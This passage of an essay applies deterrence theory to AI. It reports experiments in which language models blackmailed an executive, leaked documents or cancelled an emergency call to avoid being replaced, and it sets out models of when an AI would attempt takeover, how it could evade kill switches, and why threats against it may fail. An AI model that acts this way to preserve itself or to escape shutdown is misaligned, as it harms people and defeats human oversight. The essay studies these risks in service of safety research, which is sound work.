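The best-known experiment on threats to a model itself is *Agentic misalignment*, published in June 2025 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Agentic misalignment* tested 16 models from several companies. Each model played Alex, an AI agent that handled email at a fictional company and could send messages without approval. Alex read that the company would shut it down and replace it later that day, and that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge of the replacement, was having an affair.

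The experimenters varied two pressures. One was the threat of replacement. In versions without it, the emails said clearly that the company would keep the model. The other was a conflict of goals, in which the prompt told the model to serve American interests and the company then adopted a more global outlook. They ran each version 100 times per model. Under both pressures, 15 of the 16 models blackmailed Johnson at least once. Under the threat of replacement alone, 12 did, even though the emails said the new model had the same priorities. None did without either pressure.

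Anthropic used a different scenario to study a conflict of goals on its own. The model could leak confidential documents to a rival company that shared the model's assigned goal. Emails in the scenario guaranteed that the model would keep its position. Some of the results are below.

| Model | Blackmail: replacement and goal conflict | Blackmail: replacement only | Leak: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
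| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |

The models evidently had different things at stake. GPT-4.1 never used blackmail when it faced only replacement, but it did in 80 percent of runs when the replacement also endangered its assigned goal. Threatening that goal would probably have deterred it more effectively than threatening to replace it. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail even without an assigned goal. Anthropic is unsure why but suspects a combination of factors. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes described self-preservation as critical, sometimes assumed that shutting down a useful system must be bad for the company, and sometimes cited rules they had made up.

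In a more extreme version, the executive was trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the emergency call. With both pressures present, seven of the ten models tested canceled the call more than half the time. Anthropic calls the scenario extremely contrived and included it to see whether there was anything the models would refuse to do.

The prompts also partly explain the high rates. Anthropic revised them repeatedly to make two of its own models misbehave, and it closed off milder options. For example, other employees had already failed to change Johnson's mind, and the rest of the board was unreachable. Anthropic concedes that putting the affair beside the news of the shutdown may have encouraged the models to use it. It also said at the time that it had seen no such behavior in real use. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often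 models would blackmail people in an ordinary office. The comparison between conditions is more informative, because Claude Opus 4 went from no blackmail to 86 percent when the experimenters added only the threat of replacement.

### A penalty that good behavior cannot avoid

A threat could provoke the act it is meant to prevent. Suppose being replaced is a loss of 100 for a model. If it does nothing, it loses 100 for certain. If blackmail has a 30 percent chance of stopping the replacement, the expected loss falls to 70, so blackmail is the better choice. The company replacing the model can't deter the blackmail by threatening replacement, since it already plans to do that. It would need a further penalty with an expected loss of more than 30.

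In the scenario, the company wasn't using replacement as a deterrent. But if a developer did announce that it would replace any model that behaved badly, a model that expected to be replaced anyway would have the same motive for blackmail as Alex, which is the assurance problem Schelling described.

Assurances also have to be believable. Some models doubted the company's statement that the new system had the same priorities, and one objected that nobody could verify it. That statement was about the model's goals, not its survival, but models could also doubt a promise to spare them if they behave well.

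Some of the models seem to have weighed consequences, as deterrence requires. In an earlier demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 listed five options with arguments for and against each. It wrote that blackmail might backfire and would leave evidence, then chose blackmail. This evidence is only suggestive because, as Anthropic points out, a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its choice.

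An instruction with no penalty attached had a surprisingly large effect on blackmail. Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96 to 37 percent when its prompt included an instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage. A similar instruction, also without a penalty, reduced leaking only from 96 to 75 percent. Researchers who test threats in future will need to compare them with an instruction alone, or they may attribute the instruction's effect to the threat.

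### Later Claude models

Anthropic later reported in *Teaching Claude why* (2026) that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has had a perfect score on this test and never resorts to blackmail. A perfect score is less reassuring because models tend to behave differently when they believe they are being tested. Anthropic withheld full results on these scenarios from the Haiku 4.5 system card, its report on the model's testing, because the model so often remarked that it was in such a scenario, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

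The improvement came from training that involved no threats. Anthropic first trained a model on examples in which it had resisted similar temptations, but this cut its rate of misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent. Rewriting the examples so that the model also reasoned about its values cut the rate to 3 percent. A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

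This favors the view of Soares and colleagues that developers should change a system's motives if they can, instead of adding penalties. If the newer models really do accept replacement, threatening to replace them would also do little or nothing to deter them.

A model that behaves well on one test may still misbehave elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in testing after it was trained on similar scenarios, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in very different situations. Anthropic also says its checks can't rule out a Claude model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

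### Models as national leaders

Wargames give models a threat closer to those in nuclear deterrence. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had chosen. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

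At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, the crisis escalated to threats of a strategic strike, which would hit the enemy's homeland. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation's random accidents escalated its already extreme actions. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly.

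Nuclear threats seldom made opponents back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, which included alerts and threats as well as strikes, and after 18 percent of the actions that used nuclear weapons. Payne reports that they more often escalated in turn. The few threats that worked came from players that had already shown they would follow through.

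The game's rules explain some of this. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but the victory conditions did not count dead civilians or ruined cities. In terms of the inequality, escalating brought a large *G*, and the model had to imagine much of *L*. A human player who cared only about winning might have been nearly as aggressive.

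The 25 percent figure also isn't a success rate for deterrence, because it counts responses to nuclear moves in a crisis already under way, when the player making the move usually wanted its opponent to retreat. Schelling called that compellence and thought it harder than deterrence. When deterrence works, the opponent never takes the action the threat was meant to prevent, so there is nothing to count. A fair judgment of the threats would also require knowing how often the same models stepped back when nobody had threatened them.

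Other results suggest that the models did take a threat's credibility into account. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had the larger nuclear arsenal but usually held back, and its opponents learned that they could safely pressure it. It lost all four of those games against the other two models. Its *L* was large, but its opponents put *r* close to zero. Payne's claim that credible threats speed up a war is harder to accept. He relies on a game between two copies of Claude, which believed each other's threats and used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn. Two copies of Gemini, which trusted each other much less, did so on the first turn, and two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without either using a nuclear weapon.

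GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. It won six of eight against the other models and used nuclear weapons in every deadline game. On Payne's scale, where 450 is the first use of nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out war, its median peak rose from 175 to 900. In one game, Claude was well ahead on the eleventh of twelve turns and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won. A deadline lowers *N*, the value of not acting, because a player that is behind will certainly lose if it waits. The change in behavior fits the theory well, but the deadline games also had different storylines, so Payne can't be sure how much the deadline mattered.

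Earlier studies had also found models too ready to escalate. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) found this in several models in simpler conflicts. Payne reports that Lamparth and colleagues then compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models were significantly more aggressive and that how the scenario was framed strongly affected the models' choices. Payne acknowledges that his own 21 games are too few for firm statistics. Researchers have continued to test newer models, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) also covers arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

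### Playing a part

In each of the main experiments, the model played an assigned role. One of Payne's two leader profiles described someone unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take big risks, so a model that made wild threats in that role may have been following its instructions. Payne answers that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in both roles. This makes it unlikely that the profiles alone produced the behavior, but a model could keep a consistent style across roles without sharing the aims of the characters it plays.

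A model with access to email can harm someone by sending a blackmail message even if it is only playing a part. But whether a model has settled preferences matters a great deal for deterrence, because a threat has to target something the model will still value when it makes its choice. In the scenario about leaked documents, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals, changing only a few lines of text each time. The model leaked the documents in 2 percent of runs when its goal was to put ethical principles first and in 84 percent when its goal was individual autonomy. A threat that would deter a model with one of these goals might be useless against a model with another.

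A short addition to the prompt was also enough to raise Llama 4 Maverick's blackmail rate from zero in the main scenario to 12 percent. *Survive at All Costs* (2026), however, provides some evidence that prompts don't cause dangerous behavior simply by suggesting it. In its tests, models under pressure to survive behaved dangerously at comparably high rates even after the experimenters removed particular risky options and then the whole list of choices. But the prompts still told the models that their survival was in danger, so the results don't show how much the models would value survival in other settings.

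The models in these experiments were also far from able to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic judged in *Teaching Claude why* that failings such as a tendency to blackmail did not yet pose catastrophic risks, because AI was not capable enough. Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, because of recent incidents in tests of hacking ability.

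It isn't clear whether a more capable system would be easier or harder to deter. It might weigh penalties more consistently than Claude Opus 4 or GPT-5.2 did, and one of MIRI's seven conditions is that the target responds to incentives. But it would have more ways to escape the penalty. Alex could do little except send emails, and the rules of Payne's game fixed what each side could do to the other. A dangerous system in the real world would have to judge whether people could carry out their threat, and it might be able to stop them.

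## Whether the threat could be carried out

A threat to punish an AI system works only if people can still carry it out after the system has acted. Nuclear powers solved this problem with second-strike forces, which could retaliate even if the enemy's attack succeeded. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling wrote that having a force that can survive is perhaps the most important requirement of all. People may have no such force against an AI system. If the system takes control of the computers, communications and weapons they would have used against it, they can't punish it afterwards, so they could punish only systems that tried to take control and failed.

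### A threat that lapses

The nuclear examples kept *r*, the chance of punishment, the same however likely the attack was to succeed. If people can punish only a failed attempt, and always do, *r* equals the chance of failure, 1 − *s*. The system then acts when

*s·G − (1 − s)·L > N*

With *G* = 100, *L* = 200 and *N* = 0, this simplifies to 300*s* > 200, so the system attacks once *s* exceeds two thirds. At *s* = 0.6 its expected gain of 60 is smaller than its expected loss of 80, so it holds back. It attacks at *s* = 0.9, where the expected gain is 90 and the expected loss is 20. A reliable second strike would deter it in both cases.

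A heavier penalty raises the threshold, (*L* + *N*) / (*L* + *G*), but can't raise it to 1 as long as *G* is larger than *N*. If *L* is 2,000, the system holds back until its chance of success passes about 95 percent. To deter a system with a 99 percent chance, *L* would have to be at least 9,900. The threat therefore works on weak systems, which would probably fail anyway, and stops working as systems become more capable, though the capable systems are the ones people most need to deter.

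The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a similar choice in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025). He calls the AI's desire for power "ambition" and its dislike of trying and failing "failure aversion". A superintelligence that could take over the world easily and in many ways would hardly need to consider failure, so it would attack if it even slightly preferred a successful takeover to its best alternative. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI catastrophe mostly concern systems this powerful.

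Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, assumes that a takeover always succeeds. In his model, an AI earns a steady reward for as long as it runs. Suppose the reward is 1 per period, the AI values each period 1 percent less than the one before, and people have a 1 percent chance of shutting it down in each period. Cooperating is then worth about 50, and taking over is worth 99 minus its losses from the fight. The AI attacks unless those losses would exceed about 49.

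The risk of shutdown doesn't deter an attack in this model, because only systems that cooperate face it. If people raised the chance of shutdown to 5 percent per period, cooperating would be worth only about 17, and the AI would have more reason to attack. Shutdown can deter an attack if takeovers can fail. With the original 1 percent risk, a takeover that worked half the time and otherwise ended in shutdown would be worth 49.5 before subtracting losses from the fight, slightly less than cooperating.

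Saklakov also shows that no stable peace is possible if the AI loses nothing by attacking, because people who understood its incentives would shut it down first, while they still could.

In *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) reach a similar view of deterrence without a formal model. They wrote the paper at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. They argue that sanctions, lawsuits and even military force might lose their effect once an AI could copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy.

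### Stopping an AI that has spread

While an AI agent remains on its operator's computers, the operator can stop it by cutting off its computing power. In NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, the computer security researcher Nicolas Papernot explains that this gets harder once the agent has escaped, because if it had spread as a computer worm, people would have to stop every copy at the same time, device by device. Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centers.

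In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a 2025 study for RAND, Michael Vermeer considers what the United States could do about an AI that had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. He told Vox that when such scenarios come up, "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". He examines what would have to be true for each of three such options to work. He chose them because they might have a global effect and the United States might be able to carry them out quickly and alone. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to one data center, and any attempt to deter or persuade the AI.

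The most violent option is to explode nuclear warheads in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer thinks a worldwide effect would probably take hundreds of explosions. Nobody can know in advance how much equipment they would destroy, and data center buildings may protect the equipment inside. The pulse might do more damage to power grids, which people need and the AI might not. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. If the AI had backups or shielded robots, the explosions would cripple human society without defeating the AI. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable.

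The goal of shutting down the internet would be to stop the AI from spreading further and coordinating its copies. But the internet has no central switch. The American government would need control of many organizations at once, some of them abroad, and the network's designers built it to keep working when parts fail. A capable AI might also find ways to communicate that people don't normally use. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to hunt down its copies without the internet. Meanwhile, the shutdown would disrupt banks, emergency services, industrial controls and the armed forces.

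The last option is to fight the AI with other software. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would multiply and use up the computing power the AI needs, and "hunter/killer" AI, which would find and delete copies of the rogue system. These would do less damage to people than the other options, and he considers them relatively more likely to work, though highly speculative. A hunter might need as much independence as the system it was hunting, and people could lose control of it too. It would have a big advantage in computing power, because people could give it entire data centers while the rogue AI had to scavenge for computers.

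Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not be effective against an AI that has spread worldwide. He deliberately studied an extreme case, so his findings have little bearing on a system that its developer can still isolate. But they give reason to doubt that people who failed to stop an AI early could always punish it later. The options also look weaker as punishments than as defenses, because an AI that could communicate without the ordinary internet would lose little if the internet were shut down, however much that harmed everyone else.

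### The cost of switching it off

Even people who could carry out the threat might decide not to. The French had the same doubt about American promises to defend them, because the Soviet Union could have destroyed New York if the United States retaliated for an attack on Paris.

In one respect, threatening to switch off an AI is more believable than threatening nuclear retaliation. If a system has just attacked and failed, switching it off protects people from its next attempt, so they have a reason to do it even if they care nothing about punishment. But Papernot expects computing power to become harder to use as a kill switch as businesses and institutions automate more of their work, because cutting it off would stop legitimate services along with the dangerous system. He describes the costs as "enormous".

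Suppose that people carry out the threat after a failed attempt with probability *w*. The expected loss is then (1 − *s*)·*w*·*L*, and the threshold for *s* falls as *w* does:

| Chance that people respond to a failed attempt (*w*) | The system attacks once *s* passes |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | 67 percent |
| 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 20 percent | 29 percent |

The threat weakens as a system becomes more capable, because the system has a better chance of success and people are likely to depend on it more. A model becomes harder to switch off once thousands of hospitals use it, even if it didn't plan this and they adopted it only because it does its job well. A system could also use salami tactics, gaining access to one network at a time without ever doing anything bad enough to justify shutting down the internet.

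American politicians have tried to settle in advance who would give the order. The AI Kill Switch Act, which members of both parties introduced in late July 2026, would require developers of the most advanced models to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) reports that it would also let the Department of Homeland Security use the switch. On September 16 the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, and by September 20 the AI Kill Switch Act had stalled. Governor Gavin Newsom of California then ordered a panel of experts to study kill switches, two years after vetoing a bill that would have required them.

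A law like this could raise *w* by sparing officials an argument about their powers in the middle of a crisis. They would still have to decide whether the danger justified the damage from using the switch. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro that a switch could cause disruption and economic harm if officials used it too aggressively or without clear standards. Officials who shared this worry might wait for better evidence while the system spread.

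RAND has had people rehearse such a decision. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants played senior members of the National Security Council and had to recommend a response to the president. Rehearsals could shorten the argument in a real crisis, but they can't reduce the damage the shutdown would cause.

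### Leaving something to chance

Schelling answered the doubt about New York and Paris with "the threat that leaves something to chance," the subject of a chapter in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells his story of two climbers roped together at the edge of a crevasse, each trying to get their way in an argument. Neither can believably threaten to jump, because the fall would kill both. But one can move closer to the edge, where the ground is slippery. The other then has a reason to give in, even without believing that anyone would jump on purpose.

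In a nuclear crisis, a government could similarly let the danger of an accidental war grow without deciding to start one. An essay in War Room (2026), a US Army War College publication, recommends this as a way for the United States to deter China when others doubt American resolve.

For AI, the idea would mean arranging a penalty that might follow an attack even if no leader ordered it. Data centers could be set to stop unless their staff regularly renewed permission to run, or operators in many countries could each have the power to cut a system off. These arrangements would make up for leaders' lack of will to retaliate, and any that survived a takeover might restore part of a second-strike capability. A foreign government might also be able to bomb the system's data centers if the system had not reached that government's forces.

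Let *q* be the chance that the penalty follows a successful takeover, and assume again that it always follows a failed one. The system now acts when

*s·G − (1 − s)·L − s·q·L > N*

With the usual figures, a system with an 80 percent chance of success holds back if *q* is above one quarter, and a system certain to succeed holds back if *q* is above one half. An uncertain penalty could therefore deter a very capable system, if the system couldn't disable the penalty first.

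That condition is hard to meet. A system planning a takeover would look for such arrangements and might wait until it could defeat them, so the conflict between announcing a switch and keeping it secret arises here too. Generous and colleagues already worry that developers train AI on public discussions of how to detect and counter it, and compare this to giving an enemy one's war plans. People could announce that a penalty exists without explaining how it works, but the system might then suspect a bluff.

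Accidents are the other drawback. If an automatic shutdown had a 2 percent chance each year of going off by mistake, it would have about an 18 percent chance of doing so within ten years. That would harm people even though the AI had done nothing wrong. A well-behaved system that expected such accidents would also have more reason to attack, as in Saklakov's model. Schelling's climbers are in equal danger and can step back together, whereas an internet shutdown might harm people badly and the AI very little.

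### While the threat still works

The two-thirds threshold applies to the system's own estimate of its chance of success, which may be lower than its real chance. A system can't rehearse taking over the world, and people may have defenses it doesn't know about. If it thought its chance was equally likely to be 90 percent or 30 percent, the average would be 60 percent, and it would hold back. But an overconfident system that put its chance at 80 percent would attack, and could do a great deal of damage before it failed.

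A cautious system might also wait. If it has a 50 percent chance of success today and expects a 90 percent chance in a year, the threat only postpones the attack. Waiting is risky for the system, since its developer might retrain or replace it, and it gives people a year to prepare.

The gain in time matters because dangerous systems will probably not start out all-powerful. In *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, an earlier version of his argument, Carlsmith points out that when an AI is far from certain to succeed in seizing power, its choice depends on how much worse failure would be than its best peaceful alternative, as well as how much better success would be. He thinks these weaker systems could be extremely useful for AI safety research and cybersecurity, which would make their successors easier to control. If so, a threat that worked for only a few years could still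 be valuable.

It is also uncertain how many systems would need deterring. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the usual arguments for expecting AI to resist shutdown depend on substantial additional assumptions and evidence. A system with no wish to take over won't attack even when *s* passes two thirds, but developers can't yet be sure which systems lack that wish.

Measures that lower *s* avoid much of the difficulty because they work before or during an attack. They are also unusually effective when punishment depends on failure. If better defenses cut the system's chance of success from 80 to 50 percent, its expected gain falls from 80 to 50 and its expected loss rises from 40 to 100, so the value of attacking drops from 40 to −50. If the chance of punishment were fixed, the same defenses would reduce that value by only 30.

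Some of these defenses are ordinary security work. According to Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organizations in August 2026 to give AI agents access only to what their tasks require. It also said that stopping an agent's program may not be enough, so emergency controls may have to restrict the agent's network access and cut its connection to the computers running its model. Generous and colleagues want the government to have resources and dedicated teams ready before an AI escapes.

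Opinions differ on how far such measures could go. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a RAND paper that presents an optimistic view of protecting American infrastructure, even from a superintelligence. Vermeer is less hopeful once a crisis has become global, and thinks preventing one is imperative.

He does think that planning with other governments and companies beforehand could allow many local and national responses instead of a single global measure that would probably fail and do enormous damage. Threats to respond would also be more believable if the responses were less disruptive. If hospitals and banks had practiced working without AI, officials would have less to fear from switching it off. Increasing *w* from 20 to 80 percent in the earlier example would raise the system's threshold for attacking from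 29 to about 62 percent.

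## Whether a rational system would give in to threats

Strategists usually say that deterrence needs a rational opponent, but rationality can also undermine deterrence. A rational threatener may be unable to make a threat it intends to carry out, because retaliation often gains nothing once deterrence has failed. A rational target may decide that it will do better by never giving in.

### Why retaliation is hard to mean

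Suppose an attack would cause a country a loss of 100, and retaliating would raise that loss to 120. The chance of an attack is 50 percent if the country has no intention of retaliating and 5 percent if it sincerely intends to. The intention cuts its expected loss from 50 to 6, so the country should form it. But if the attack comes anyway, the country has already lost the 100, and retaliating would only add to the loss. A rational government would therefore not retaliate, and an opponent who understood this would have little reason to fear that it would.

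Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, added a moral version of the problem. He imagines a nuclear power that can prevent an attack only by really intending to retaliate, since leaks or spies would expose a bluff. It also knows that retaliating would be wrong, because it would kill many millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race. Kavka draws three conclusions, which he calls paradoxes:

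- It can be right to form an intention to do something wrong. An intention normally matters because of the act it leads to, but a deterrent intention also changes what other people do, and if it succeeds, the act never happens.
- A rational and morally good agent cannot form this intention. It knows that it would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate, and a rational agent can't intend to act against reasons that it accepts as conclusive.
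- It can therefore be right for a good agent to corrupt itself until it is willing to retaliate.

An obvious objection is that bluffing would be easier than corrupting oneself. Kavka replies that an agent can try both, and bluff if it fails to become vengeful enough. But he also thinks bluffing is usually promising, so few real situations will fit his description exactly.

Some threats against AI come close to the case Kavka describes. For example, officials who cared about the public would find it hard to threaten to shut down the internet and mean it. Kavka mentions that a defender can leave retaliation to someone known to be vengeful or to a machine that retaliates automatically. The automatic shutdowns in the previous section would work like that machine.

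Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, points out that the paradox doesn't arise when retaliation serves a real purpose. Switching off an AI after a failed attack serves one, because it prevents another attack. The paradox does arise for penalties that protect nobody, such as adding sand to the beach to spite Bostrom's grain-counting AI.

### Gauthier's defense of retaliation

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to show in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984) that a rational agent can mean such a threat. As MacIntosh (1991) explains in *Retaliation Rationalized*, Gauthier starts from cases in which intending an act is best for an agent but performing it is not. Gauthier argues that the intention is rational because having it benefits the agent, and that acting on a rational intention is also rational. On this view, the country in the example should retaliate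 when the attack comes, even though it loses another 20 by doing so.

Lewis agrees with most of Gauthier's paper but rejects the inference that if it is rational to intend to retaliate, it is rational to retaliate. He argues that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different actions, so the first can be rational and the second irrational. Brams and Kilgour believe that Gauthier's calculation makes sense only if a prior commitment ensures that retaliation will follow.

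Lewis's objection is hard to answer when a government can reconsider after an attack. Gauthier later revised his argument, noting in a footnote to *Assure and Threaten* (1994) that the paper sometimes departs significantly from his earlier one. Philosophers usually take the later theory to support keeping promises but not carrying out failed threats. Someone who keeps a promise after receiving help is still better off than with no promise and no help, but a country that carries out a failed threat only adds to its losses.

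### A target that refuses

A target can also benefit from binding itself in advance. Suppose a threatener demands something worth 10. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the threatener loses 20 and the target loses 50. The first number in each cell is the threatener's payoff and the second is the target's.

| | Target yields | Target refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Threatener makes no threat** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
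| **Threatener makes a threat and means it** | 10, −10 | −20, −50 |

A target that decides only after hearing the threat compares a loss of 10 with a loss of 50, and yields. The threatener expects this, so it makes the threat and gains 10. If the target has committed to ignoring threats and the threatener knows it, a threat would lose the threatener 20, so it makes none and both get 0. If both have committed themselves, the threatener carries out the threat and gets −20 while the target gets −50, the worst result for each.

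A target can deter a threat without being certain to refuse. If the threatener thinks the chance of refusal is *p*, its expected gain from making the threat is 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below one third. If *p* is one half, the threatener expects to lose 5.

Refusing is also risky for the target, because some threateners will carry out their threats anyway. If the chance of meeting one is *q*, a target that always refuses loses 50*q* on average, while a target known to yield loses 10. Refusing is the better policy only when *q* is below one fifth.

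### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, argue that a rational agent should refuse blackmail even if it never committed to refusing beforehand. Under the more familiar causal decision theory, an agent compares the effects each action would cause. Under functional decision theory, it treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best results. The difference matters when someone else can predict the output, because an accurate model of an agent will reach the same decision as the agent, just as two calculators on opposite sides of the world give the same answer to the same sum.

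In one example, a blackmailer has a program that will publish information costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each unless the victim pays her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts the victim's behavior perfectly, and she starts the program only if she foresees that the victim will pay.

An agent that follows causal decision theory pays when it receives the blackmail letter, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer chose this agent because she predicted it would pay. An agent that follows functional decision theory would refuse, reasoning that if its decision procedure led to refusal, the blackmailer would have predicted this and sent no letter. She never blackmails this agent because she can predict its refusal.

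Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who makes mistakes. If she wrongly expects payment from 0.09 percent of the agents that would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average, slightly less than the $1,000 she demands. If her error rate is above 0.1 percent, the agent should pay, and few real threateners could predict anyone accurately enough to stay below that rate. The threshold is so low because the threatened harm is a thousand times the demand. In the payoff table, the harm is only five times the demand, so the agent can tolerate an error rate of up to one fifth. Refusing is therefore riskier against catastrophic threats than against moderate ones.

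Many people will find it perverse to refuse once the letter has arrived and the program is running. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that agents disposed to refuse seldom receive such a letter. Their answer is close to Gauthier's argument about retaliation, and they list his 1994 paper among the forerunners of their theory. Lewis's reply also applies here. It may be rational to become an agent that refuses and still be irrational to refuse once the threat is real.

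The theory also requires an agent to work out what would follow if a mathematical function gave a different output from the one it actually gives. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this. They claim an advantage only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does in that problem and not on how it makes decisions, but they have not managed to define fairness precisely.

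Whether an agent gives in can depend on its theory of rationality, as another example from the same paper shows. A homeowner hears a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor then writes to her that exactly one of two things is true: the house has no termites and she will pay the predictor $1,000, or it has termites and she will refuse. An agent following evidential decision theory picks the action that would be the best news, so she would pay, because paying would mean that the house had no termites. Causal and functional agents refuse, because paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. A causal agent therefore resists this trick but gives in to the blackmailer with the program, while an evidential agent gives in to both.

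### Telling blackmail from deterrence

An AI system that ignored every threat would ignore deterrents as well as blackmail. In both cases, someone threatens to harm the target unless it does what they want, and carrying out the threat may harm the threatener too.

Most people would say that a blackmailer demands something the victim is entitled to keep, whereas a deterrer demands only that the target leave others alone. This distinction depends on some agreement about who is entitled to what, and a misaligned AI may not share human views on that. It might think it is entitled to control its own computers and see a threat to take them away as extortion.

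It may be more useful to ask what the threatener would do if the threat could not influence the target. The blackmailer in the example would do nothing, because publication would ruin her too. People would still switch off an AI that was attacking them, to stop the attack. An AI known to ignore threats would still be switched off, so it would gain nothing by ignoring the threat of shutdown. Penalties that people would impose for their own protection should therefore deter even a system that refuses blackmail on principle, provided it has something to lose.

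Some penalties are hard to classify this way. Lewis notes that a country can stake its reputation on a threat, which gives it a reason to follow through later. People dealing with many AI systems might similarly punish one to warn the others, which could be worthwhile even if that system had never cared about threats. But if all the systems ignored threats, the punishment would have no purpose.

### Commitment races

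In the payoff table, the side that visibly commits first gets the outcome it prefers. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, worries that this will push AI systems to commit too early. He describes agents that care only about expected consequences as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats unless they worry enough about their reputation.

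He illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, as long as the other driver sees it. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

Committing "first" means committing before learning of the other agent's commitment, whichever was made earlier. Learning of a commitment puts an agent at a disadvantage because it must then take that commitment into account, so agents have a reason to commit before they have learned or thought very much. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AIs that each resolve, early on, to punish bullies heavily, but that use different standard formulas to decide what a fair bargain is. Suppose they later have 100 to divide, and one system's formula entitles it to 55 while the other's entitles it to 50. Each considers the other's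 claim 5 too high, and their commitments require them to fight over it.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent systems might not foresee this, because the pressure is to act before they have finished thinking, so a system might be less wise when it commits than it would be later. He also argues that even if threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, they may be more common among AIs, because an AI could bind itself by changing its own code, which a person can't do, and some AIs may be harder to retaliate against. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily couldn't make herself do it.

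Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races are a serious problem, but attempts to dismiss them have run into problems. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, posted in April 2025, suggested that a superintelligence could resist the other side's influence by making its commitment before simulating that side. Within days, the post's writer reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, though the proposal might still keep a small overlap in claims, like the 5 above, from ending in disaster.

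People and an AI system could also race to commit first. People would want to commit to penalties before the system committed to ignoring them, but the earlier they did so, the less they would know about which behavior was dangerous. They might bind themselves to punishing something harmless.

### Surrogate goals

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann looks for a way to make threats less damaging when someone carries them out. According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea of surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, while at CLR, and Baumann named it the following year.

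In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, and Bob might threaten to kill her unless she pays him. She gives herself another goal, to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across. She cares about this so strongly that Bob threatens to make the sphere instead. If Alice refuses to pay and Bob carries out his threat, he makes the sphere and she stays alive.

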